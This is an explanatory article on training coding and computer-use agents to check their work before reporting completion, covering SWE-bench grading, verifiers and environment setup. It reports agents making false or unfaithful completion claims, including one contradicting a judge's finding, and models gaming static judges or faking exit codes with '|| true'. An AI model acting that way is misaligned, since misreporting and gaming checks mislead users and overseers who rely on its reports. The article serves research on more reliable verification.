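# Training coding and computer-use agents to verify their work before declaring completion

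## What it means for an agent to check its own work

A coding agent is a large language model connected to tools, usually a command line and a file editor, that let it read, change and run a software project. A computer-use agent operates an ordinary computer through its screen, pointer and keyboard. Both finish a task by telling the user what they have done, and the user often reads little besides that report. How far the report can be trusted depends largely on whether the agent checked its work just before writing it, for example by running the program or reopening the saved file. Researchers now try to train agents to make such checks before they report, and to choose checks that could reveal mistakes.

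An invented bug shows the difficulty. A Python project contains a function that averages a list of numbers:

```python
def average(numbers):
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

A user complains that `average([])` should return 0 but raises an error. An empty list has length zero, so the function divides by zero. The agent that picks up the complaint misreads it. It assumes that the caller passed no list at all, and it adds two lines to handle `None`, Python's marker for a missing value:

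```python
def average(numbers):
    if numbers is None:
        return 0
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

It then runs the function on `[2, 4]`, gets 3, and reports the bug fixed. `average([])` still raises the same error.

The agent edited the right function and ran a test, which passed. But the same test would have passed before the edit, and it would also pass after a correct repair, so its result gives no information about the bug.

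### Three ways to a false report

This agent ran a check that could not detect the fault. It could have made the same false report after running no check, or after running `average([])` and disregarding the error it saw. The user would read the same report in all three cases, but each failure needs a different fix.

The most obvious failure is running no check. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *EXECCRITIC*, point out that an agent repairing a bug decides whether to test the repair, so it can submit a patch without any local evidence that it works. Relying on stale evidence is also a failure of this kind. An agent may test its code, edit it again, and report based on the earlier run. For this reason, *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) counts a claim of verification as supported only if a relevant check ran after the last change to the source. Otherwise, the claim remains unsupported even if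 the patch later turns out to be correct.

A check that cannot detect the fault is harder to spot, because the record contains a real test and a real pass. Tao and colleagues describe a bug almost identical to the invented one: the function breaks on an empty list, the agent repairs the ordinary case, and then it tests the ordinary case. They write the situation as

$$(p, \mathcal{E}) \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)$$

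where *x* is the task, *p* the patch, *E* the evidence gathered for it, and π the model that produces both. (If the agent runs no check, *E* is empty.) One misreading of the task can shape the patch and the evidence together, and more tests from the same agent may simply repeat it.

A pass can mislead in other ways. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, separates the check an agent requested, whether it reached the code in question, what result it gave, and what the agent then claimed. If a typo in a patch crashes the test program before it calls `average`, the function being tested, the outcome is unknown, neither a pass nor a fail. A test can also reach its target and pass for the wrong reason. Gao describes a bug in Django, a Python web framework, where calling `flush()` on an output wrapper did not flush the underlying stream. The project's test wrote some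 text, called `flush()`, wrote more text, and confirmed that the stream had been flushed at some point. One patch passed this test by flushing the stream on every write, even though `flush()` itself was still broken.

An agent that ignores a failure already has the information it needs. *AgentSWE* (2026), a study in which coding agents build other agents, describes a model that declared its web-research agent complete and claimed that every citation resolved, one round after it received an automated judge's finding that no citations matched. A better test would not have helped, because the model's report contradicted the evidence it already had.

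### Words for checks and claims

A *verification action* is any step an agent takes to learn whether its work is right, such as running a test or reopening a saved file. A *substantive check* is one whose result would differ if the work were wrong in a way that matters to the task. A *perfunctory check* gives the same reassuring result either way. The same check can be substantive for one task and perfunctory for another. The test on `[2, 4]` is perfunctory here, but it would be substantive if the user had complained that `average` divides by the wrong number.

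One can measure the difference by replacing the work with a wrong version and seeing whether the check's result changes, a property called *counterfactual sensitivity*. Testers often make the wrong version by deliberately planting a fault in a copy of the program, which is then called a *mutant*. A check makes a *false acceptance* when it passes wrong work, as the Django test did, and a *false rejection* when it fails correct work.

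A *false completion claim* is a report of success on a task that the agent did not complete. It is one kind of unfaithful reporting, which *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) defines as any false or unsupported claim by an agent about its own actions and results. An agent that accurately describes unfinished work does neither, while an agent that finishes the work but misreports how it tested it is reporting unfaithfully without making a false completion claim.

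Researchers also define a bad claim differently. *AgentSWE* counts a builder's report as unsupported only when the record contradicts it, while Yang and colleagues also count claims that go beyond what the record establishes. The agent with the `[2, 4]` test would fail the broader standard, but its claim of "fixed" might pass the narrower one because nothing the agent had seen contradicted it. A reported rate of false claims therefore depends partly on which standard the researchers used.

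### The loop, the scaffold and the record

The way an agent stops is largely mechanical. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how it works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, instructions and a list of tools. The model responds with either a tool request, such as running a command, or a message to the user. If it requests a tool, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model writes a message instead, which ends the turn.

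So the message itself ends the turn, and the basic loop has no separate step for checking whether the work is right. The turn ends when the model writes "I fixed the bug", whether it has just made its first edit or spent an hour testing.

The *scaffold*, or harness, is the program around the model. It supplies the tools and instructions and determines what feedback the model receives. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the scaffold and model together. This matters here because a scaffold can encourage or even force a check that the model would have skipped. The *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt, including the model's reasoning, its actions and their results. Researchers read it to find out whether a check happened.

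### How SWE-bench Verified grades a patch

A *test* is a short piece of code that runs part of a program to see how it behaves. The part that can fail is usually an *assertion*, a statement that some condition must hold:

```python
assert average([2, 4]) == 3
```

An assertion stops the test with an error if its condition is false. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes assertions from print statements, which only show a value. `print(average([2, 4]))` would show a wrong answer without raising an error, so somebody has to read the output and judge it.

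A *patch* is a file that lists which lines of a program to change and how. Much of the research on coding agents grades patches with *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a collection of real repair tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task pairs an issue, which is a bug report or feature request on the code-hosting site GitHub, with the change that human developers made to resolve it. That change had to come with tests. Jimenez and colleagues ran the tests before and after applying the developers' repair, and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing (a *fail-to-pass test*). The tasks also have *regression tests*, which pass both before and after the repair and check that a patch does not break behaviour that already worked.

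OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a subset of 500 tasks. Ninety-three software developers screened a larger sample, with three of them labelling each task, and OpenAI removed those with vague issues or unfair tests. Grading goes as follows:

1. The agent receives the text of the issue and the project as it stood before the repair. It does not see the grading tests.
2. It edits the code and submits a patch.
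3. The grading program applies the patch to a copy of the project and runs the fail-to-pass tests and the regression tests.
4. The task counts as resolved only if both sets pass. There is no partial credit.

For the invented bug, a fail-to-pass test would assert that `average([])` equals 0, and a regression test might assert that `average([2, 4])` equals 3. The agent tested only behavior that already worked before its patch. The patch passes the regression test but fails the fail-to-pass test, so the task stays unresolved.

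Self-checking takes skill on this benchmark because the agent cannot see the grading tests. It can run the project's existing tests and write new ones, but it has to work out from the issue what a correct repair would do. The benchmark judges correctness solely by the grading tests, which are fallible. One issue in the original SWE-bench reported that a setting called `copy` had no effect. The test required a deprecation warning with exact wording that was not in the issue, so a sensible repair would have failed. Screening did not remove every such case. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites tests that reject correct repairs, and signs that some of the problems were in models' training data, as reasons for no longer reporting scores.

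### Agents that work through the screen

Computer-use agents take screenshots, click, type and scroll, so they can operate almost any program a person can. They rarely have a test suite to run. Whether their work is correct depends on the *final state*, which is the condition of files, settings and application data when the agent stops. The screen may not match that state. In Anthropic's example, an agent says it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Graders check the state directly where they can. In WebArena, a set of browser tasks, they check both that the confirmation page appeared and that the order went through. The agent can usually check only the interface, and it can fail in the same three ways: it may not check at all, it may check a page that would have appeared regardless, or it may see an error message and still report success.

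### How training changes what an agent does

Developers can ask an agent to check its work in the prompt, or use a scaffold to require it. Training tries to make checking a habit of the model itself. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* that training can teach reliable verification without the need for larger models.

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model to imitate trajectories that developers consider good, making it more likely to produce the same text and actions in the same situations. If the examples include a test before every report, the model learns to include one too. However, it may learn the appearance of testing more readily than the judgment behind it.

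In *reinforcement learning*, the model makes its own attempts at a task, a grading procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. An *outcome reward* depends only on whether the finished work is correct, for instance 1 if the patch passes the grading tests and 0 otherwise. A *process reward* depends on how the agent worked, which can include how it checked its results.

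Much of the work on coding agents uses Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. The model attempts the same task several times, and GRPO scores each attempt against the others. For *G* attempts with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, attempt *i* has the *advantage*

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

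that is, its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose an agent tries the `average([])` repair five times and succeeds once. The mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4 (treating the five attempts as the whole population), so the successful attempt has an advantage of 2 and each failure has −0.5. Training then raises the probability of what the model wrote in the successful attempt and lowers it for the rest. GRPO limits how far one update can move the model and penalises drift from a reference copy.

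If all five attempts succeed or all five fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, and a small constant, like the one mentioned in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), prevents division by zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that when nearly all attempts have the same result, the standard deviation shrinks and the advantages grow. A success has an advantage of 3 when one attempt in ten succeeds, but only 1 when half succeed.

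With an outcome reward, every part of an attempt receives the same advantage, which makes checking harder to teach. If the one successful attempt got the patch right by reading the code and never ran it, training reinforces skipping the test along with the good edit. If a failed attempt included an excellent test whose output the agent misread, training discourages running the test as well as misreading it. These effects may even out over many tasks if checking raises the chance of success, but the reward still encourages checking only indirectly.

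A process reward can target the check itself. *DeepSeekMath* tried process rewards for mathematics, scoring each step of the reasoning and crediting each part of an answer with the rewards from that step onwards. For a coding agent, the obvious equivalent is a bonus for running a test before reporting, which the agent that tried `[2, 4]` would receive.

Training these agents therefore involves two problems. The first is getting an agent to check its work at all, when it can end the task by saying it is done and the outcome reward depends only on the patch. The second is rewarding only useful checks, so that the agent earns credit for trying `average([])` but not for trying `average([2, 4])`.

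## The gap between producing a solution and verifying it

Checking its work helps an agent only if it can tell its good solutions from its bad ones. People often assume it can, because many problems are easier to check than to solve. For example, filling in a sudoku takes trial and error, but you can check a finished grid just by looking for repeated numbers. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a measurable version of this intuition, called the *generation–verification gap*.

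Their definition has a generator *f*, which produces answers, and a verifier *g*, which scores them. The same model can do both jobs. *J*(*f*) is the average true quality of the generator's answers, which is simply its accuracy if every answer is either right or wrong. The verifier has no access to the true quality, so it gives each answer a score *û_g*, and a function *w* converts scores into weights. Reweighting the generator's answers produces a new distribution, and the gap is the improvement in average quality:

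$$\operatorname{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

In the simplest case, *w* is 1 above some threshold and 0 below it, so the verifier discards low-scoring answers. The gap is then the accuracy of the answers it keeps minus the accuracy of all of them. If 40% of a model's answers are right, and 55% of the kept answers are right, the gap is 15 points. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest gain possible, because a generator that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one point.

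The gap shrank when the verifier stayed fixed and the generator got stronger, because a better model's mistakes are harder to spot. On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one point for every model, since a model that does not know a fact has little to check it against.

### Running code and rereading it

Song and colleagues also had models filter their own answers, train on the ones they kept, and repeat. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, which makes sense because the process added no new information.

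Running a program provides information that rereading it does not. A model that rereads `average` has to predict what the code will do, and if it mistook `if numbers is None` for a check that covers an empty list when writing the code, it will probably make the same mistake again. The Python interpreter runs the code and raises a `ZeroDivisionError` when the list is empty. Mohsin and colleagues also treat execution as evidence beyond the agent's own judgment, and in their experiments repeated self-review usually left the code unchanged.

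The Qwen Team (2026) made a more direct comparison in *The Verification Horizon*, training models to build web pages with several automated judges as the source of reward. The static judges looked at screenshots and source code. An interactive judge used a list of clicks, keystrokes and scrolls, which a real browser carried out while recording the results. Under the static judges, models learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer styling and script code. With the interactive judge, output length stayed stable and test scores were higher. The evidence is a set of training curves from the team's own models, but it is plausible that static judges would reward extra code even when it doesn't make the page work better.

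Running a program shows only what it does on the inputs tried, so an agent needs another source for what the program should do. In the invented bug, the expected result of 0 came from the user's complaint. An agent that expected an empty list to raise an error would run `average([])`, see the error, and count it as a pass.

### How much a pass should raise confidence

Suppose 40% of an agent's patches are correct, and a check accepts 90% of correct patches and 70% of wrong ones. Out of 100 patches, 36 of the 40 correct ones pass, and so do 42 of the 60 wrong ones. Of the 78 patches that pass, about 46% are correct, so passing the check raises the probability that a patch is correct by only six points.

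Now take a check that accepts 80% of correct patches and 13% of wrong ones. It passes 32 correct patches and about 8 wrong ones, so roughly 80% of the passes are correct. In general, if *p* is the share of patches that are correct, *α* the share of correct patches the check accepts and *β* its rate of false acceptance, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p\,\alpha}{p\,\alpha + (1-p)\,\beta}$$

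| Accepts correct patches | Accepts wrong patches | Chance correct after a pass | Chance correct after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 46% | 18% |
| 80% | 13% | 80% | 13% |
| 70% | 70% | 40% | 40% |

The check in the last row is perfunctory, so its result leaves confidence at 40%. As Song and colleagues define the gap, it is about 6, 40 and 0 points for the three checks. The first check passes more good work than the second, but a pass from it is much weaker evidence that the work is correct. The strength of that evidence depends on the ratio *α*/*β*, which is about 1.3 for the first check and 6.2 for the second.

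A weak check also limits what an agent gains by trying again. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a formula for choosing at random among the attempts that a check accepts. With *a* as the probability that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and *s* as the probability that it is accepted at all, the chance of submitting a correct answer after *N* independent attempts is

$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

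The fraction *a*/*s* is the confidence after a pass, and *S_N* can never exceed it. If each attempt has a 40% chance of being correct, ten attempts will include at least one correct patch 99% of the time. But with the first check, the agent submits a correct patch only 46% of the time, and a thousand attempts would not raise that rate.

When an agent has only one attempt, even an informative check can lower its success rate if the agent discards every solution that fails. Iyengar found that, on 492 SWE-bench Verified tasks, rejecting every patch that a learned verifier scored below 0.5 cut the share of tasks resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some rejected patches were correct and the agent had nothing to submit in their place. A failed check is more useful if it prompts the agent to re-examine its patch.

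### When the patch and the test share a mistake

The 80% figure depends on the check catching 87% of wrong patches. A test written by the patch's author may catch far fewer. It can catch coding mistakes, but if the author misread the task, the test will probably be based on the same misreading.

To extend the example, suppose the agent's test still accepts only 13% of patches with slips but accepts every patch based on a misreading. If misreadings cause a fifth of the wrong patches, false acceptance rises to about 30%, and confidence that a passing patch is correct falls from 80% to 64%. If they cause half, confidence falls to 49%. More tests from the same agent could then catch more slips, but even catching every slip would raise confidence only to 52%.

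It is hard to say how common such misreadings are. The Qwen Team had a model label the feedback that senior engineers at their company gave a coding assistant. The model attributed 21.1% of the negative feedback to misunderstanding and 56.6% to errors in execution. These figures are only a rough guide because they count complaints rather than wrong patches, but they suggest that misreadings are common enough to matter.

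Having a second agent do the testing helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. Tao and colleagues, who use separate agents for repair and testing, note that both can still misread the same issue, and they found that poor tests from a separate agent can make repairs worse. Language-model judges can also share errors. On mathematics problems, Iyengar found that eight judges accepted an average of 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones, and that a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. A majority vote over nine calls to randomly chosen judges raised the acceptance of wrong answers to 53.4%. Voting did help on a set of science questions, where the judges' errors overlapped less.

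*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) offers some evidence that it helps to have a verifier start without the builder's context. In this pre-registered study, agents built software services and tested them, and a verifier without that context wrote its own tests. The verifier's tests caught more of 46 planted faults than the builders' tests did, though a few of the verifier's tests checked for behaviour that the specification did not require. However, the builders' programs were correct, so the builders cannot have misread the specification in any way that mattered. Their tests were weak because they missed subtle interactions between features, which may be easier to fix than a misreading that affects both the code and its tests.

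### Choosing among finished patches

Researchers can measure how well a verifier works by giving it many patches for the same task and having it pick one. Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) did this in *R2E-Gym* with a 32-billion-parameter coding agent that attempted each SWE-bench Verified task 26 times. The agent resolved 34.4% of tasks with one attempt. At least one of the 26 patches was correct on 64.4% of tasks, which is the score a perfect verifier would have reached.

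They compared three verifiers:

- The test-based verifier used a second model, trained to write tests, which explored the project and wrote new ones for the issue. The verifier kept the patches that did best on the project's regression tests, then ranked them by how many of the new tests they passed. It reached 43.7%.
- The learned verifier was a model trained on correct and incorrect attempts. It read the task, the trajectory and the patch, and estimated the probability that the patch was correct without running anything. It reached 42.8%.
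- The combined verifier kept only the patches with the highest learned scores and ranked those by tests, using the learned score to break ties. It reached 51.0%.

The combination worked because the two verifiers had different weaknesses. On most tasks, fewer than 20% of the generated tests gave different results for the top-ranked correct and incorrect patches. Many tests, like the one on `[2, 4]`, passed even on the unrepaired code. Others failed on the correct repair, usually because of bugs in the test. On a small number of tasks, up to 10% of the tests were *toxic*, meaning they passed wrong patches and failed correct ones.

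The learned verifier could always produce a ranking, but part of its evidence was the agent's own account of its work. In one failed attempt, it relied heavily on a passage beginning "Great! The fix works" and judged the patch correct. The agent's confidence is poor evidence here because the check is meant to test whether that confidence is justified. The trajectory was still useful overall. Removing it reduced the verifier's score to 37.6%, while removing only the agent's written thoughts lowered it by about 1.5 points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from the agent's actions and their output.

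Later work has improved on the individual verifiers. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had a strong model explore each project and write a checklist for a correct repair, with items such as whether the patch meets the issue's requirements and avoids unnecessary edits. A second model then marked each patch against the checklist without running the patch. The checklist beat both generated tests and a model that judged the patch directly, but the comparison did not include a mixture of tests and judgment like the one that worked best for Jain and colleagues.

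*SWE-World* (2026) describes a verifier that predicts a detailed test report for a patch before judging it. With eight candidates per task, this verifier raised the resolved rate from 55.0% to 68.2%, while the learned verifier from *R2E-Gym* reached 59.4% with the same agent. The *R2E-Gym* verifier's score is therefore no longer a good guide to what learned verifiers can do.

A verifier adds less when the agent is stronger. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) tested MiniMax-M2.7, which resolved 75.47% of tasks unaided. When the same model chose among three finished attempts, it resolved 75.85%, at three and a half times the cost. The difference is well within the variation between runs.

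| Study | Attempts per task | No selection | Generated tests | Model as judge | Best selection method | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 26 | 34.4% | 43.7% | 42.8% | 51.0% (combined) | 64.4% |
| Raghavendra and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder | 16 | 39.6% | 49.0% | 50.2% | 54.2% (checklist) | 65.6% |
| Zou and colleagues, MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 | 75.47% | not tested | 75.85% | 75.85% | 82.20% |

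The best methods in the first two rows captured a little over half of the possible improvement, while the model in the last row captured about 6%. This fits Song and colleagues' finding that the gap shrinks as the generator improves, but the studies differ in other ways too. MiniMax-M2.7 judged its own work and chose from only three attempts. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent, the same procedure gained 1.7 of a possible 8 points. The benchmark's own tests also reject some correct patches, so part of the shortfall may reflect faulty grading. Zou and colleagues had more success checking a few individual actions during the work, which brought MiniMax-M2.7 to 77.20% and cost 9% more than a single attempt.

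### The argument that checking is becoming the harder part

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team argue that capable coding agents can now produce elaborate solutions easily, and that verifying those solutions has become the harder task, contrary to the old intuition that a solution is easier to check than to produce.

The team argues that no check can directly measure what the user wants, so tests, checklists and model judges all stand in for it. The user's request leaves much unsaid, and users often do not know what is missing until they see a bad result. The team found extreme cases among coding tasks built from GitHub changes, where some tests checked behaviour unrelated to the task's description and others required the program to reproduce a spelling mistake.

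Training adds a second difficulty, because a model rewarded for passing a check becomes better at passing it, including in ways that do not serve the user. A check that worked for a weak model may therefore fail for a stronger one. The team judges checks by three standards: whether they are cheap enough to use at scale, how much of the user's intention they capture, and whether they remain reliable when a model is trained against them. In their view, unit tests are fairly cheap and fairly reliable under training but capture little of the user's intention. Model judges capture more but are easier to exploit, and human experts are too expensive to use at scale. The team concludes that developers must keep improving the checks as agents improve, and it pairs tests with monitoring of the agent's behaviour.

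Iyengar studied 17 models' answers to short programming problems, using a stricter test suite to find wrong answers that the original tests had passed. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong answers from the weakest model and 31% of those from GPT-4o. A similar pattern appeared when learned scoring models judged mathematics answers, but it disappeared when Iyengar adjusted the passing score for each model that wrote the answers, which can't be done with a fixed test suite.

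*TestSuiteBench* (2026) provides the closest comparison of building and checking, since it had agents write both programs and test suites from the same specifications. Their programs passed up to 93% of the reference tests, and on average 88% of the tests they wrote were valid, but they struggled to write suites strong enough to catch violations of the specification. The agents understood what the software should do but had trouble anticipating all the ways it could fail.

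*A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes an agent-written version of `less`, a Unix program for paging through text, that accepted eleven command-line options but ignored them. The program still had this fault after four rounds of auditing, and it passed 1,217 of 1,221 tests.

The evidence better supports a narrower version of the Qwen Team's claim, that checking has improved more slowly than building. None of these studies measures the difficulty of checking and building on a common scale. Vague requests also long predate coding agents, but agents now produce far more plausible work to check, with mistakes that are harder to see. The team also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves as specified. That rules out a universal verifier, but anyone can still test a specific case, for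 example by running `average([])` and checking the result.

### Where checking is still cheap

Checking a solution remains much easier than producing one when someone has already stated exactly what counts as correct. Sudoku is an example, and Song and colleagues tested it with four-by-four puzzles. The largest Qwen-2 model solved 8.8% of them, and filtering its own answers added 17 points. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing because they could not reliably apply the rules even to a finished grid. A short program could have checked every grid perfectly, so an agent that can write and run code does not have to depend on its own reading of the grid.

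Many software tasks have similar advantages. A bug report that gives an input and the expected result supplies most of a test. An agent that rewrites an existing program can compare its version with the original, or run the original's tests, as *TestSuiteBench* points out. An agent writing software from scratch has neither a reported expected result nor an original program to check against.

Existing software can sometimes serve as the test. The agents in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* also wrote a version of `make`, a tool that builds programs from their source files. The researchers used it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other packages, including PostgreSQL and SQLite. These packages already relied on `make`'s features, so nobody had to think of each feature and write a test for it. The researchers considered this a substantially stronger check than tests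 derived from the specification the agents had used, but it requires a machine that can build all of that software.

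## When the agent cannot run the tests

A check that runs code needs a working *environment*: the language, libraries, tools and services the project relies on. Jimenez and colleagues prepared the SWE-bench environments by hand, but most projects do not come with one ready. An agent that cannot build the environment can only read a patch before reporting on it.

### What has to work before a test can run

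Developers usually build environments in *containers*, isolated Linux systems that they can discard and recreate. The instructions for building a container are often in a text file called a Dockerfile. In *SETUPX*, Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2026) had several agents set up 100 Python projects in containers and sorted the failures into four categories. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running on a Qwen model, failed on 27 projects, with some failures in more than one category.

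| Category | Share of Claude Code's failures |
|---|---|
| Incompatible language or library versions | 22% |
| Missing compilers, build tools or native libraries | 19% |
| Invalid or incomplete package installation | 37% |
| Unsuitable way of verifying the setup | 26% |

A wrong language version can stop the work at once. The business application ERPNext required Python 3.14, but its container had 3.11, which could not parse the newer syntax. Other version errors appear later. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that installed version 17 of Node, a program for running JavaScript, while setting up a project called DataHub. The installation succeeded, but seven commands later the project's web interface failed because that version lacked an old hashing method that the build tool needed.

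Dependencies fail partly because a package's install name can differ from its import name. Code that contains `import docx` needs the package `python-docx`, but *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (Pan, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) shows a setup tool, Repo2Run, installing the wrong package, `docx`. Even the right package may depend on software outside Python. The audio package `sounddevice` installs without errors, but importing it raises an error if the PortAudio system library is missing.

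Services and network access do not fit neatly into the four categories. The tests for a database client may need a running database server, and nearly every installation downloads something. In one of Zhou and colleagues' larger tasks, the project download timed out after five minutes and left an empty folder.

The agent also needs the right test command. Django's tests run through the script `runtests.py`, so an agent that defaults to `pytest`, the usual command for Python tests, may see errors unrelated to its patch. *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (Vergopoulos, Müller and Vechev, 2025) describes a system that looks for the command in the project's README, contributor guide and automated-build files. When a test run fails, a language model classifies the cause as the command, the installation or the project's code.

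Kuang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents*, planted errors in README files and asked agents to set up the projects. The agents could often locate an error but struggled to use the feedback to fix it.

### Why a zero exit code proves little

An *exit code* is the number a program returns when it ends. Zero conventionally means that the program ended without an error, but an installer that returns zero may still have installed the wrong version of Node or the wrong `docx` package.

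Zhou and colleagues measured how much this matters. One agent, the "prosecutor", inspected each finished environment, tried its imports, documented commands and tests, and listed specific faults with evidence. Another agent, the "judge", reran one or two commands for each reported fault and dismissed the faults it could not confirm. An environment passed if no faults remained. Three specialised setup tools had success rates 23 to 52 percentage points higher by their own signals than by this procedure. The largest gap was for a static check, which looks for missing imports without running the program. It passed 90% of projects, while the judge passed 38%. Part of the gap comes from the stricter standard, since not all the tools were designed to make every documented command work.

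An exit code can also be nonzero when the environment works, as in a test run with 2,597 passes and 3 failures. In most shells, `pytest | tail`, which prints only the last lines of the output, returns the exit code of `tail`, which is normally zero even when tests fail.

### Three ways of judging a setup

EnvBench, a 2025 benchmark of 994 Python, Java and Kotlin projects, uses the easiest standard to apply. It checks Python projects for missing imports and tests whether Java and Kotlin projects compile. Neither check runs the projects' own tests, so neither would detect a missing database.

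*EnvPilot* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) requires a completed test run. Its benchmark, AES-Bench, has 112 tasks in nine programming languages, each tied to one version of a project. A language model reads the log and checks that the tests started, finished and produced a summary. Failed assertions are acceptable because they show that the test ran, but a missing import or a crash counts against the setup. The model's verdict matched that of human experts on 451 of 460 attempts.

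A completed run may still cover only part of the test suite. Suppose a project has 200 tests and a faulty environment can load only 40 of them, all of which pass. The summary would read "40 passed", which looks perfect. Pan and colleagues guard against this by fixing the number of tests in advance. They had Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 5, build each environment in three independent attempts, confirmed that it had not changed the project and that the count was stable, and kept the largest count. For project *r*, with reference count *D*ᵣ, the score is

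$$\mathrm{ESSR}_r = \frac{\min(\text{passed}_r,\, D_r)}{D_r}$$

The faulty environment now scores 20% instead of 100%. But the reference omits any test that Claude Code never managed to load, and a test that fails because of a bug in the project lowers every system's score.

Pan and colleagues also report a simpler measure, the share of projects for which `pytest --collect-only` returns zero. This command finds and imports the tests without running them. The two measures can differ widely because some requirements matter only once a test starts. In environments that passed collection, 55.6% of the remaining test failures were operational errors, mostly because services such as a database had not been started. Another 21.9% were runtime errors caused by missing settings.

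### How often agents succeed

Pan and colleagues tested their system, Graph2Env, and several others on 200 Python projects, running every system on the inexpensive model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They rebuilt each environment from scratch before scoring it.

| System | Projects whose tests could be collected | Average share of reference tests passing |
|---|---|---|
| Graph2Env | 81.0% | 59.3% |
| Claude Code | 71.5% | 50.3% |
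| SetupX | 52.5% | 45.9% |
| SWE-agent | 50.0% | 35.6% |
| Repo2Run | 42.5% | 34.7% |

These projects were harder than average, because the researchers favoured ones that a screening agent could not set up within ten steps. On the 43 hardest, Claude Code's collection rate fell to 51.2%.

SetupX, built by Zhou and colleagues, reached 92% on their own benchmark but 52.5% here. The projects, the model and the standard of success all changed, so the drop cannot be attributed to any one of them. Still, it makes 92% a poor estimate of how often a coding agent will have a working environment.

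Li and colleagues report higher rates for HerAgent with GPT-5.4, between 80.0% and 94.0% on four benchmarks, but they count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. On SetupBench, one of the four, the rate was 90.7% by that rule and between 68.5% and 75.9% for the individual rounds. The higher figure is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt worked.

### Undoing mistakes and reusing old fixes

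Setup is hard to repair because one bad installation can alter packages that later steps depend on, and uninstalling it may not restore them. HerAgent deals with this by saving copies of the container as it goes:

1. It divides the setup into blocks with distinct purposes, such as installing the language or the project's dependencies, and gives each block a small check.
2. It runs a block and, if the check passes, saves a snapshot of the container.
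3. If the block fails, it tries repairs. When one works, it writes the repair into the setup script and reruns the block from the previous snapshot.
4. If no repair works and the cause seems to lie in an earlier block, it restores the snapshot from before that block and continues from there.
5. At the end it runs the whole script in a clean container.

The agent rarely went back to an earlier block, doing so in only 20 cases across the four benchmarks, 14 of which ended in success. Writing repairs into the script mattered far more. When Li and colleagues removed that step, 66.7% of SetupBench tasks still passed every block in the container where the agent was working, but only 37.0% passed when the script ran in a clean container. Final success was 25.9%, compared with 90.7% for the full system. An agent that tests only in the container it has been modifying may be relying on changes that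 other users won't have.

Graph2Env also replays its script from scratch, and it keeps a graph of what the project needs, what depends on what, and which needs it has met. When Pan and colleagues added the initial graph and script to SWE-agent's prompt, the agent's collection rate rose from 50.0% to 62.0%.

SetupX and EnvPilot reuse experience from other projects. Each entry in SetupX's store links an error to advice, commands and a record of how often they helped. SetupX takes a snapshot before trying a suggestion. The store raised SetupX's pass rate from 82% to 92%. But when Zhou and colleagues added irrelevant entries and removed the step where a model chooses among the retrieved entries, the pass rate was 81%, slightly lower than with no store.

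EnvPilot drew 667 entries from old setup attempts, each with a problem, a solution and a command. Over three runs, these entries raised its average success rate on AES-Bench from 62.2% to 74.1%. In one comparison, however, success on C and C++ projects fell from 68% to 60%, a difference of only two projects. Both teams excluded their test projects from the store so the agents could not look up the answers.

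Reinforcement learning can also train a model to write the setup script. PIPer, a 2025 system from several of EnvBench's creators, takes this approach, and Li and colleagues class it with methods that generate a whole script at once. The quality of the success signal matters even more in training than in a benchmark, because a model rewarded for a zero exit code could learn to end its commands with `|| true`, which makes a failed command return zero.

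### What a broken environment does to training

Training a coding agent to repair bugs depends on working environments, because the reward comes from running the grading tests. Chen and colleagues note in *EnvPilot* that a stable environment lets the agent learn from the code rather than from setup errors. If the environment fails, there is no test result, and the training program has to record something in its place.

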